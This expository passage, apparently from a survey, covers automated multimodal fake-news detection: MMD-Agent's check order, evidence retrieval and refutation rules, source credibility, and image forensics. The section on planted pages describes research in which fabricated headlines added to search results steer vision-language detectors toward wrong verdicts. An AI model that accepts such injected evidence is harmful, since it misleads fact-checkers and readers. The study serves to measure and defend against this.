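MMD-Agent's checks are not independent of one another. One model performs all three, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, the reasoning from each stage goes into the prompt for the next. The picture check may therefore produce a different result than it would alone.

In the Halvik report with the edited bridge, the model writes that the flood was severe and that the facts support the report before it examines the picture. One would expect a broken bridge after a severe flood, so the model already has a reason to accept the picture. If it had examined the picture first, it would not have had that explanation ready.

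The order can now change the real-or-false verdict too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the picture check catches 80% of false pictures when it works alone but only 50% when it is given a favourable verdict on the text. The other rates stay as before. With the text first, a false picture passes all three checks with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.85, about 38%, so the system labels 62 of the 100 false pictures false. With the picture first, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.85, about 15%, and the system labels 85 of them false. The argument from the product therefore no longer applies, but the example does not show that the picture should go first, because a favourable verdict on the picture might weaken the text check in the same way.

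Studies of other language-model pipelines have found evidence of this kind of influence. *Detection Without Correction* describes a failure in which a later stage treats wrong content from an earlier one as authoritative and passes it on unchanged. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports an experiment with 346 errors planted in a four-stage pipeline (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer). A GPT-4o judge detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Detection by checking against retrieved documents also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. These pipelines pass text between stages and don't verify photographs, so the results make the mechanism plausible but don't show how strong it is in MMD-Agent.

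*Detection Without Correction* (2026) calls the failure "inherit-propagate". It could happen with the reported ninety deaths in Halvik. If the text stage finds nothing against the death toll and records it as plausible, the later stages start from the assumption that the flood killed ninety people.

Jiang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving each check to a separate agent with its own inputs. The text agent receives the caption and the Wikipedia results, the picture agent receives the picture and a tool's description of it, and only the pairing agent receives both caption and picture. They describe each agent's answer as conditional on the earlier verdicts, but this adds little in practice because a later agent runs only when every earlier verdict was "original". More importantly, the later agents do not receive the earlier agents' written reasoning.

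One drawback of the separation is that a picture agent without the caption can't check facts that depend on it. The agent can detect a face in a river, but it can't look up whether the bridge in the photograph still stands, because it isn't told that the bridge is supposed to be in Halvik. Jiang and colleagues also made several other changes, including sampling each agent's answers repeatedly, so their results do not show how much the separation itself helps.

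Cui, Zou and colleagues criticise the fixed sequence more broadly in *T2Agent*, arguing that early mistakes affect later decisions. Their system estimates which fault is most likely in each item and uses that estimate to guide the search. It still calls the whole item false when one check reports a fault with high confidence. Otherwise, it combines the results, assuming they are independent evidence. The type of fault it names can therefore still depend on which one it investigates first.

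Shopnil and colleagues removed individual checks from MERIT, which tests whether the checks act as separate gates. MERIT passes the results of all its checks to a language model, which is told to judge an item authentic only if all three signals pass. If the model applied that rule strictly to fixed results, removing a check could not lower the share of real items that get through. Removing the text check raised that share from 65.67% to 76.33%, while the share of false texts caught fell from 84.33% to 68.67%. But removing the picture check lowered the share of real items that got through to 63.0%, and removing the pairing check lowered it to 62.0%. The likely reason is that the judging model calls more items false when it has less evidence. With no checks, it called 97.3% of the real items false.

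### Skipping a check after a pass

MMD-Agent skips the remaining checks only after one has flagged the item as false, when later checks can't change the verdict. *DIVER* (2026) presents a system that can also skip a check after the item passes an earlier one. After processing the text, the system uses CLIP to score how well the claims match the picture. It runs a computationally intensive forensic examination of the picture only if the score is below a threshold learned in training.

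Skipping forensics when a picture fits its caption saves money on many items, but it can change the verdict. The edited photograph of Halvik shows brown water, a main street and a damaged bridge, which closely fits a report about a flood. The match score would probably be high, so the system would skip the only check designed to find the edit. A forger who wants to support a story will normally make a picture that matches it, so the rule tends to skip forensics on the more skilful fakes. Pictures that clash with their captions, like the one with the Queen's face in the Thames, are more likely to get the full examination.

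A check can also be skipped unintentionally. When Shopnil and colleagues rebuilt MMD-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the model refused to analyse 93.1% of the images at the picture stage. The cascade still produced a verdict for each item, but most items received only the other two checks. It passed more real items than MERIT did (71.33% against 65.67%), which Shopnil and colleagues attribute partly to these refusals. It also labelled about 74% of the items with false pictures as false, but many of those verdicts probably came from the other two checks and so were right for the wrong reason, which a real-or-false score cannot reveal.

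### What the cascade achieved in 2024

Liu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6-34B, the best open model in their comparison, to test whether splitting the task helps. They began with one prompt that asked directly for the label. Next they split the task into the three stages, asking only for a verdict at each, and then added written reasoning to one stage after another. The figures are F1 scores on the 1,000 validation items, and the last column is the macro-F1.

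| Version | Real | Textual distortion | Visual distortion | Mismatch | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 58.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 25.7 |
| Three stages, verdicts only | 45.8 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Reasoning about the text | 46.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| Reasoning about the picture as well | 46.8 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Reasoning about the pairing as well | 51.1 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 49.9 |

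With one prompt, the model identified no false pictures correctly. Splitting the task into stages fixed the worst of this failure, and when Liu and colleagues added reasoning to a stage, it helped mainly that stage. Once the text stage was complete, its score stayed at 37.6 in the remaining rows, and the picture score then stayed at 61.7. This is expected in a cascade, because a later stage cannot revise a label that an earlier stage has assigned.

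The score on real items fell from 58.5 to 51.1. It dropped most when Liu and colleagues introduced the three stages, which fits the earlier observation that a genuine report can now be wrongly flagged at any of three stages. The score recovered a little as the checks improved.

GPT-4V gained less but started higher. Its macro-F1 on the validation set rose from 51.0 with one prompt to 61.6 with the cascade. The single prompt already listed the three questions in the same order and told the model to stop at the first fault, so the improvement comes from working through them as separate steps, with reasoning and a search. Liu and colleagues did not report any other order, so these results don't show whether checking the text first is best.

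The improvement was almost entirely in naming the type of false news. On the 10,000 test items, GPT-4V's four-way macro-F1 rose from 48.8 to 61.5, but its macro-F1 for telling real items from false ones fell slightly, from 74.2 to 72.8. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained about four points on that simpler task. The cascade would have added little to GPT-4V for a platform that only wants to flag suspicious posts, but much more for an editor who needs to know what to correct.

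Liu and colleagues also put three specialist detectors into the same cascade: FakingFakeNews for the text, LNP, which looks for unusual noise patterns, for the picture, and HAMMER for the pairing. The cascade reached a macro-F1 of 22.5, below what LLaVA-1.6-34B managed with one prompt. The sensible order did little to help because the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar material. After training on 1,000 MMFakeBench items, HAMMER's score on that benchmark rose from 44.1 to 72.4, but its score on DGM4, its original dataset, fell from 83.2 to 63.2.

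Among the smaller models, the main effect of the cascade was to stop them from giving the same answer to every item. With a single prompt, VILA-13B gave one answer for every validation item, and had a macro-F1 of 11.5 and an accuracy of 30.0%. With the cascade, it used all the labels but often chose the wrong one, and its macro-F1 nearly doubled to 22.7 while its accuracy fell to 28.7%.

The checks raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's average time per item from 5.97 seconds to 49.04, because the model now wrote out its reasoning and extra steps such as finding the key entity. Memory use stayed at 82 gigabytes. The eightfold increase in time matters a great deal to a platform with millions of posts to check, though little to a fact-checker with ten suspicious ones.

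### Repeat tests since then

The cascade also helps newer models. Jiang and colleagues ran MMD-Agent with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that runs on one consumer graphics card. Its macro-F1 on 1,000 MMFakeBench items was 60.2, compared with 37.0 for a single prompt. The 60.2 is close to GPT-4V's result in 2024. On a mixture of items from three other datasets, including VERITE, the cascade raised the same model's score from 28.9 to 43.5, so it still helped, but much of the performance on MMFakeBench did not carry over.

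Using GPT-4o, Cui and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 61.4 with the cascade and 49.2 with a single prompt. Accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 61.6%, so the cascade spread the correct answers more evenly over the types without producing many more of them. Systems that choose their own checks have since scored higher. *MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-way accuracy of 70.4% for one such system.

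The cascade did much worse when Cui and colleagues tried it on AMG, a benchmark that divides fake news into five types of fault. With GPT-4o, it labelled only 30.6% of the items correctly. Of the 973 test items, 575 are real, so a system that always answered "real" would have scored 59%. The cascade got about 298 items right, so it must have mislabelled at least 277 of the real ones. Cui and colleagues blame errors that spread from stage to stage. False alarms at individual checks would produce the same result, since one is enough to reject a genuine report, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

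## What counts as credible evidence against the text?

A language model's training data cannot show whether ninety people died in yesterday's flood, so the first check in the cascade depends on outside sources. *Refuting evidence* is information from a credible outside source that contradicts a claim. A failed search for support is not refuting evidence, and a system that treats it as such will label a lot of true news false.

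### From a news text to a verdict

Most text checks go through similar steps. The fact-checking program Loki, which *WildSEEK* (2026) uses to grade answers from language models, splits a text into separate claims, drops those not worth checking, writes search queries, collects pages and compares each claim with them. For the Halvik report with the invented death toll, that means roughly this:

1. The model picks out the entities (the river Senn, the town of Halvik) and the claims. The river flooded the town on Tuesday night, four hundred people left their homes, and ninety people died.
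2. It writes a query for each claim worth checking, such as "Halvik flood Senn deaths".
3. A program runs the search and returns a handful of pages.
4. The model, or a fixed rule, decides which pages come from a credible source and concern this flood.
5. The model compares the claim with the remaining pages and gives a verdict.

A bad query can undermine every later step of verification. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) requires queries to target concrete facts such as dates and quantities, use wording likely to appear in government releases, news articles or official statistics, and include enough context to exclude events with similar names. A search for "ninety dead" alone, for example, would return reports of other disasters.

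Relevance depends partly on dates. A police report of no deaths at six on Wednesday morning doesn't contradict the text if it appeared on Friday, since a toll can rise in two days. Similarly, the official count of 160 deaths in Nepal doesn't by itself refute the Spanish-language post about thousands of deaths, because confirmed tolls rise as rescuers find more bodies. Adding the 558 missing people gives 718, which does refute the post if the list of missing people was nearly complete.

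MMD-Agent and AgentM3D do much less than this, because Wikipedia is their only outside source for the text. For Halvik they would retrieve an encyclopaedia article about the town, which is unlikely to mention Tuesday night. In AgentM3D, Jiang and colleagues added a small language model that looks for logical contradictions in the caption, and a critic model that gives a low score to any verdict that goes beyond its evidence.

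### Refuted, supported, or not enough evidence

Fact-checking systems usually choose among three verdicts. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopaedia and then checks it, defines them strictly. "Supported" means the evidence states or directly implies the claim. "Refuted" requires a positive statement logically incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. Everything else is "insufficient", including cases where the evidence doesn't mention the subject. According to *LLMpedia*, a model without this rule tends to treat evidence that omits a fact as evidence that refutes it, which inflates the count of false claims.

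By this standard, a statement from the Halvik authorities that nobody died refutes the report of ninety deaths. Ten articles about the flood that give no death toll neither support nor refute the report.

A model might not follow the rule in its prompt, so the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) enforces it afterwards with an ordinary program. The model gives each passage a stance (for or against the claim) and a confidence. The program rejects "supported" or "refuted" unless at least one passage has the matching stance with a confidence of 0.6 or more. "Supported" also requires the evidence to cover what the claim asserts. If passages have opposite stances, the program allows only a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence". When a claim reports what somebody announced, a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.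 These rules stop verdicts without evidence, but they are weaker against misreadings because the model assigns the stances and confidences.

MMFakeBench has no label for texts with insufficient evidence, and the cascade passes them on to the picture check. Jiang and colleagues define the text agent's task as deciding whether a claim "contradicts credible objective evidence", so a text counts as false only when a credible source contradicts it. A "real" label at the end of the cascade can therefore mean that several good sources have confirmed the text or that nobody has looked into it yet, which is usually the case for a new rumour.

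### What a refutation is worth, and what silence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule depends on the age of the claim. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are false. A search finds a refutation for 60% of the false claims and, through mistakes such as confusing two floods, for 2% of the true ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is false once the search has found a refutation is

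(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.136 ≈ 88%

If the search finds no refutation, the probability is 0.08 / 0.864, or about 9%. For breaking news, suppose a refutation exists for only 10% of false claims and everything else stays the same.

| Result of the search | False claims | True claims | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older claims, refutation found | 120 | 16 | 88% |
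| Older claims, none found | 80 | 784 | 9% |
| Breaking news, refutation found | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Breaking news, none found | 180 | 784 | 19% |

For older claims, finding no refutation cuts the chance that the claim is false by slightly more than half. For breaking news, it lowers that chance only from 20% to 19%. Almost half of all refutations of breaking news target true claims (third row), because correct refutations are much rarer than for older claims while mistaken ones are just as common. The real rate of mistaken refutations could well be above 2%, since early reports of a disaster are often muddled.

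What a missing refutation implies also depends on the share of claims that are false to begin with. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found that fewer than 10% of the claims that PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct. If 90% of claims are false and the search works as it does for older claims, a claim without a refutation still has a 79% chance of being false. A tool for professional fact-checkers and a tool that scans every post on a platform should therefore treat a missing refutation in opposite ways.

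### What Wikipedia adds

Liu and colleagues tested how much the outside source contributes to MMD-Agent. They ran the cascade with LLaVA-1.6-34B on the 1,000 validation items using Wikipedia, Google's Knowledge Graph (a database of facts about people, places and things), or neither.

| Outside source | F1, textual distortion | Macro-F1, all four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.6 | 49.9 |
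| Google's Knowledge Graph | 33.4 | 48.5 |
| None | 18.0 | 43.8 |

Without a source, the score for textual distortion falls by more than half, to barely above the 16.5 that the same model reached when it gave only a verdict at each stage, with no written reasoning. So nearly all of the apparent gain from reasoning about the text came from looking things up.

However, the test favours Wikipedia, because some of the false texts in MMFakeBench are altered Wikipedia sentences from FEVER, and the originals are on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues found that open models generally did better on these artificial rumours than on natural or ChatGPT-written ones, and they traced LLaVA's errors on the text mainly to a lack of useful outside knowledge. In one published failure, the lookup supplied only commonsense information and nothing about the event. The result is good evidence that lookup helps when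 an encyclopaedia contains the answer, but much weaker evidence that it helps with recent news.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of source. GPT-4V scored 67.2 on textual distortion in the same cascade, 29.6 points above LLaVA, while Wikipedia raised LLaVA's score by 19.6 points. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with GPT-4V, so it is unclear how much a stronger model needs the lookup.

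### When nobody has written the refutation

Glockner and colleagues argue that for most real misinformation, no document exists that contradicts it. Their main example is a rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had a reason to before the rumour. PolitiFact refuted the claim by working out why people believed it. Some vaccines contain squalene, which manufacturers harvest from sharks, and the claim rested on the false assumption that the COVID-19 vaccines used it.

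To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues went through 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and noted how the fact-checkers had refuted each one. They set aside 25 that text software could not handle, such as scam web pages and miscaptioned pictures.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| They traced the claimant's reason or source and showed that it did not support the claim | 35 |
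| They found direct counter-evidence | 20 |
| They traced the claim to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| They found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| They relied entirely on expert statements | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation depended on knowing where the claim came from. For example, one post described a protest in the Netherlands as a protest against COVID-19 measures, while the correct reports describe a protest against gas extraction. A country can have both kinds of protest, so the reports refute the post only once someone establishes that both describe the same event. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a *source guarantee*. They point out that a system given only the claim's text faces a circular problem, because it needs the link between the two descriptions to show that the claim is false but can't identify that link without already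 knowing that the claim is false.

The same could happen in Halvik. Suppose the figure of ninety comes from a police list of missing people, all of whom turned up the next day. The list doesn't mention deaths, so it can't be used on its own to refute the figure. A fact-checker who knows that the report relied on that list can explain the error in one sentence.

The sample is small and comes from two American organisations, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. The argument also concerns systems that search for the content of a claim. It doesn't rule out a program that follows links back to the first post and reads what its author read, which Glockner and colleagues recommend working towards.

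The five claims that fact-checkers rejected for lack of support break the rule that only a contradiction counts. The fact-checkers had a point, because newspapers would report it if a company really planned to kill half a million sharks. Suppose a search finds confirmation for 95% of true claims of this kind and for 10% of false ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, the search leaves 180 false claims and 40 true ones unconfirmed, so 82% of the unconfirmed claims are false. An hour after an event, the search might confirm only 30% of the true claims. That would leave 560 true claims unconfirmed along with the same 180 false ones, and the share of false claims would drop to 24%. Lack of support can thus be strong evidence, but only if somebody has correctly judged how likely the press was to have reported the matter by now. This is harder to judge than whether one sentence contradicts another,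 which is a reason to keep the strict rule for an automatic system and let a person make the exceptions.

### Evidence that comes from the fact-check itself

Once a fact-checker has published a verdict, a refutation is easy to find, so old claims are a poor test of how well a system will handle new ones. Glockner and colleagues measured this problem in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with search results. Of its 16,244 misinformation claims, 69.7% had at least one search result that their automatic patterns identified as a leak, meaning that it came from a fact-checking article or discussed the verdict. One leaked result, for a story about a woman stranded on a desert island, begins by calling the story a hoax.

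In a manual check of 230 flagged results, 83.9% were real leaks. Among 100 claims for which the patterns had found nothing, 32 also had leaks. Only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check, and ten of those 15 had leaks too.

Systems trained on such data learn to exploit the leaks. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the verdict. On PolitiFact claims, it got 59.3% right when the evidence contained a detected leak and 25.9% when it didn't, compared with 68.7% and 57.2% on Snopes claims. On PolitiFact, it did almost as well when it saw only the search results and not the claim. None of the ten real-world misinformation datasets they surveyed had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks.

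A newsroom tool that finds an existing check by Full Fact should certainly use it, but leaked verdicts are a fault in a test. The score on leaked claims predicts performance on rumours that somebody has already debunked, which are the easy ones. MMFakeBench is vulnerable to such leaks because some of its rumours come from PolitiFact and GossipCop, and a system with open web search can find the published verdicts.

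### Systems that ask questions and search

The obvious remedy is to search only pages that existed when the claim appeared. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, present a system that does this wherever the date of the claim is known, and that also blocks the major fact-checking websites. DEFAME works in six stages:

1. A vision-language model plans which tools to use, such as a web search or a search for the picture.
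2. A program runs them. A web search returns the top three pages.
3. The model summarises what is useful and adds it to a running report.
4. It discusses the claim in the light of the report and marks any gaps.
5. It gives a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system returns to the first stage, for up to three rounds.
6. It writes a short justification with links.

At the fifth stage, the third verdict prompts the system to keep searching, which suits claims whose first search finds nothing. When Braun and colleagues limited the system to one round, its accuracy on MOCHEG, a set of journalist-checked claims, fell from 59.2% to 47.7%.

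They also built ClaimReview2024+, a test set of 300 claims from fact-checks published after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. The table compares DEFAME, running on GPT-4o, with GPT-4o answering from memory.

| Test set | GPT-4o alone | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (text claims) | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| MOCHEG | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| VERITE (true or false) | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| ClaimReview2024+ | 35.2% | 69.7% |

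The last row matters most. GPT-4o seems to be a decent fact-checker on older claims, but on claims it can't have seen in training it does worse than a program that always answers "refuted", which would score 43%. DEFAME does about as well on the new claims as on AVeriTeC. In an example from Braun and colleagues, GPT-4o was shown a claim that the Slovak prime minister Robert Fico was dragged into a car after being shot. It refuted the claim for lack of evidence, which is the error *LLMpedia* warns about. DEFAME found reports of the shooting by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and confirmed the claim.

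The AVeriTeC result deserves less weight. Of the 500 claims, 305 are refuted, so always answering "refuted" scores 61%, and GPT-4o alone is hardly better. DEFAME also searched a collection supplied with the dataset instead of the web. That collection contains the necessary evidence among about 1,000 unrelated documents, which removes the difficulty Glockner and colleagues describe, because the counter-evidence is always there.

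Date limits can also fail to exclude existing debunkings. When the published data for ClaimReview2024+ gave no date for a claim, Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, and by then other outlets may have debunked the rumour. They also examined 119 of their system's errors on VERITE and ClaimReview2024+. The most common error was confusing similar labels such as "refuted" and "misleading". In other cases, the system used up its three rounds without finding enough evidence, often because the evidence was in a video or behind restricted access, or it settled on a verdict too early.

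LRQ-FACT, the system in *Can LLMs Improve Multimodal Fact-Checking by Asking Relevant Questions?* (Beigi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), starts one step earlier, by having a language model work out what to ask, as human fact-checkers do. The model writes five questions about the picture, which it has not seen, and five about the claims in the text. A vision-language model answers the first five from the picture. For the others, the system runs a Google search, finds the relevant passages in the text of the top ten results and answers from those alone. A judge model then reads everything and chooses one of the four labels. It is instructed to label a claim textual distortion if the evidence contradicts it.

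The questions are mostly sensible. GPT-4o rated 93.6% of the text questions and nearly 73% of the picture questions relevant, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human annotators. The effect on MMFakeBench was large. In the table, GPT-4o plays every role and the test has 1,000 items. (The published table and the discussion of it give opposite labels to two of the versions. The order here follows the discussion, which fits the other results better.)

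| Version of LRQ-FACT | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no questions | 49.2 | 60.9% |
| Picture questions only | 64.3 | 62.1% |
| Text questions only, answered from memory | 59.6 | 61.7% |
| Text questions only, answered by search | 61.8 | 64.7% |
| Both, text questions answered from memory | 66.5 | 65.5% |
| Both, text questions answered by search | 71.6 | 70.8% |

Macro-F1 rose by 22.4 points, 17.3 of them without any search. Asking questions made the model examine each item more closely, and outside evidence added the remaining 5.1 points. On DGM4, macro-F1 rose from 39.9 to 45.8 without search and to 49.2 with it. On Factify, a dataset that supplies reference documents for each claim, it rose only from 72.5 to 75.2.

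Some of the improvement comes from the system becoming more suspicious. Beigi and colleagues report that, once it had the questions, the system caught more false texts and false pictures but recognised fewer real items and fewer mismatches. They compare the extra caution to that of a human expert, but for a platform it means putting warnings on more honest posts. They acknowledge that they did not test random questions as a control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on asking good ones. They describe the search without mentioning a date limit or a block on fact-checking sites, so some of the 5.1 points may come from published verdicts.

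### Who decides which source is credible

A rule that requires a credible source needs a way to recognise one. The simplest is to trust a single source, as MMD-Agent does with Wikipedia. DEFAME accepts whatever Google returns, relying on the variety of the results and on Google's quality controls. Braun and colleagues list this reliance as a limitation and suggest adding outside credibility ratings.

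Research on credibility distinguishes two grounds for trusting a source, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that face conflicting facts. *Presumed credibility* rests on general assumptions, such as that a government office is more reliable than a social media account. *Reputed credibility* rests on what third parties report about a source. Most methods in use in 2026 build on one or the other.

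The strictest approach is an allowlist of trusted websites. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* fixes its list before any search, so that individual annotators can't decide case by case what to believe. It leaves out two fact-checking sites because they might reveal the answer, and blogging services because it is often unclear who wrote or is responsible for a post. This makes for a clean benchmark, but in daily use it would also exclude an eyewitness who is the first to post.

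Ratings by outside organisations are more flexible. A common choice is Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) used it to compare the sources that AI systems and human volunteers cited in Community Notes on X. The AI systems cited outlets in the highest categories more often. They also scored higher on a second scale, which combines six sets of expert ratings, averaging 0.787 out of 1. So models can be good at choosing respectable sources, though a respectable outlet may have published nothing relevant to the claim. A bigger problem is that Media Bias/Fact Check covers only Western sources, according to *WildSEEK*, so the Nepalese newspapers closest to the August flood would probably have had no rating.

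A language model can fill the gaps by rating websites itself, with mixed results. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.3, an open model by Meta. The model correctly rated one unreliable site "low", but its reason was that it had found no information about the site. It rated the *Witney Gazette*, a local newspaper in Oxfordshire that Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly credible, only "medium", apparently because it is local. A model that treats little-known sites as unreliable would underrate the kind of local paper that would know how many people died in Halvik.

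*MEDIAREF* (2026) is a public collection of *media background checks*, short summaries of an outlet's factual record, ownership, editorial practices and political leaning, which a person or a system can read alongside the evidence. Unlike a grade, a summary preserves the reasons for distrust. For example, a newspaper owned by a mining company may be reliable on floods but much less so on mines. All of these methods assess outlets, however, and even a reliable outlet can publish an inaccurate article.

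### Reworded news and planted pages

An attacker can also manipulate the evidence. *Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DriftBench, a benchmark of 16,000 items in eight equal groups. Two groups come from NewsCLIPpings, one of real items and one of items with mismatched pictures. GPT-4o and an image generator produced the other six. Some of these have a reworded text or a regenerated picture with the same meaning, and others have an invented story, with or without an invented picture. Three graduate students compared samples with the originals and judged that almost all the reworded and regenerated versions had kept their meaning.

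Rewording the text alone made little difference to any of the six systems tested, three general vision-language models and three specialised detectors. This is plausible, because the names, places and dates stay the same and a search still finds the same reports. Performance fell when the pictures were regenerated, and a regenerated photograph has no exact copy online for a search to match. Li, Wu and colleagues report an average fall of 14.8 points in F1 for items with a regenerated picture and unchanged text. The systems mostly failed by calling real items fake. The share of real items that GPT-4o-mini recognised fell from 75.6% to 35.7%. DriftBench still counts a true report with an AI-made version of its photograph as real, though an editor might agree with the systems that such an item is fake.

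In a second experiment, the researchers added fabricated evidence to the search results for the same items. The table shows the percentage of items correctly classified as real or fake.

| System | Original items | Regenerated picture | Regenerated picture and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
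| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |

Half of the items are real, so random guessing would score 50%. Three of the six systems fell below that, which means the planted evidence was steering them towards the wrong answer. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the specialised detectors CMIE and LEMMA as more stable than the general models, but LEMMA lost 27 points, the most of any system, while SNIFFER lost only 3.2.

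The attack needs very little skill. In one published example, the caption says that the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson is enjoying the morning after a win with his horse Bobs Worth, but the photograph shows a different horse. The genuine search results were about horse breeding, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly classified the pairing as fabricated. The researchers then added one invented headline that paraphrased the caption. The model accepted the item, and its output cited the match between the first headline and the text and the absence of any contradiction.

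The evidence in that example is a list of headlines without outlet names, so the model could not tell who had published the new one. Names would help, though *The Facade of Truth* (2026) shows that repeated revision can make invented evidence look credible to a reviewer. Li, Xia and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in MM-VeriAgent, which may accumulate misleading evidence when its search fails.

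The strict rule gives some protection against planted pages that support a false report, since the system would let an unrefuted text through anyway. Such a page can still do harm if it leads the system to disregard a genuine refutation. A planted page that contradicts a true report can get it labelled false, so the rule has to demand a credible source for every refutation. An allowlist would keep out most pages an attacker could set up, but probably also the small news site in Halvik, which may be the only outlet with a reporter in the town.

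## When does a photograph count as false?

People who ask whether a picture is fake may want to know whether someone edited it, whether an AI image generator made it, or whether it shows something untrue. The answers to these three questions often differ. Most forensic programs check for editing and generation, but the label "visual distortion" depends on whether the picture shows something untrue. The table lists five pictures that might accompany the true report on the Halvik flood.

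| Picture | Edited? | AI-generated? | Untrue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the main street with a brightened sky | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph in which somebody has broken the bridge with Photoshop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generated drawing of a planned flood wall, labelled as an illustration | No | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled generated scene, like a photograph, with the bridge in ruins | No | Yes | Yes |
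| Untouched photograph of a rescue that two actors staged | No | No | Yes |

A perfect forensic program would flag the first four pictures but not the staged rescue. As a test for visual distortion, it would get only two of the five right. Editing is an especially weak reason for suspicion, because most press photographs are cropped, resized or colour-corrected before publication.

Unlabelled generated pictures that come close to the facts, such as the one of the house in Nuwakot, are harder to classify. Readers take a news photograph as a record of a real moment. If that implied claim is judged along with the contents, every unlabelled generated news picture is false, but if only the contents are judged, a generated picture of an accurate scene is not. The question seldom arises in MMFakeBench because its generated false pictures contain things that contradict fact.

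### Traces that editors and generators leave

Editing can make one part of a file statistically different from the rest. JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each. If a forger pastes in an object from another photograph and saves the result, the detail in the object and its surroundings has been rounded differently. The detector CAT-Net uses these compression traces. Another detector, TruFor, combines a picture's colours with its noise, the faint grain that a camera sensor adds, because a patch with different grain may come from elsewhere.

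Image generators leave patterns across the whole picture. Many first produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it to full size, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on one another in a regular way. Viewers don't notice this, but a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into repeating patterns from coarse to fine, can reveal unusually strong patterns at certain spacings. LNP, the detector in Liu and colleagues' cascade, uses a denoising model to extract a picture's noise, converts the noise into frequencies and passes the result to a classifier.

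A more recent approach starts with a general model that nobody trained to recognise fakes. UnivFD uses such a model to turn a picture into a list of numbers (its *features*), and compares the list with stored lists from known real and known generated pictures. In its simplest form the rule is:

generated, if distance to the nearest generated picture < distance to the nearest real picture

General features are used because a classifier trained from scratch on one generator tends to learn that generator's particular pattern and accept as real any picture that lacks it. General features describe much more than one generator's flaws, so in principle the comparison should still work on pictures from a new generator.

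### Newer generators

In practice, that advantage has mostly disappeared. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on pictures from recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Several detectors had 91% to 96% balanced accuracy on GenImage, an older benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022. On the new material, they scored between 52% and 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of real and fake pictures that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

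UnivFD scored 49.8%. It labelled nearly 99% of the real photographs as real but detected no more than 2.7% of the fakes from any generator. LOTA, another detector, also scored 49.8%, but it labelled about 90% of the fakes and more than 90% of the real photographs as fake. The results also depended heavily on the generator. DINO-Det, the best existing detector in the test, detected 86.8% of the pictures from FLUX.1 and 29.4% of those from Nano Banana 2.

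Retraining helps with some of this. Jiang, Tang and colleagues retrained the detectors on pictures from one modern generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them again on three kinds of material. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for four of the detectors, including the researchers' own, FPD.

| Detector | New generators, before retraining | New generators, after | Pictures collected online, after | Local edits, after |
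|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 49.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| LTD | 56.0 | 92.8 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| DINO-Det | 76.5 | 92.6 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| FPD | 79.8 | 96.0 | 85.0 | 63.2 |

LTD looks nearly solved in one column, but results in the next two are not much better than guessing. The local edits are real photographs in which an AI editor has removed or replaced an object or refilled part of the scene. Most of each picture is still genuine, and training a detector on fully generated pictures does little to prepare it for these edits. The forged bridge in Halvik is a local edit.

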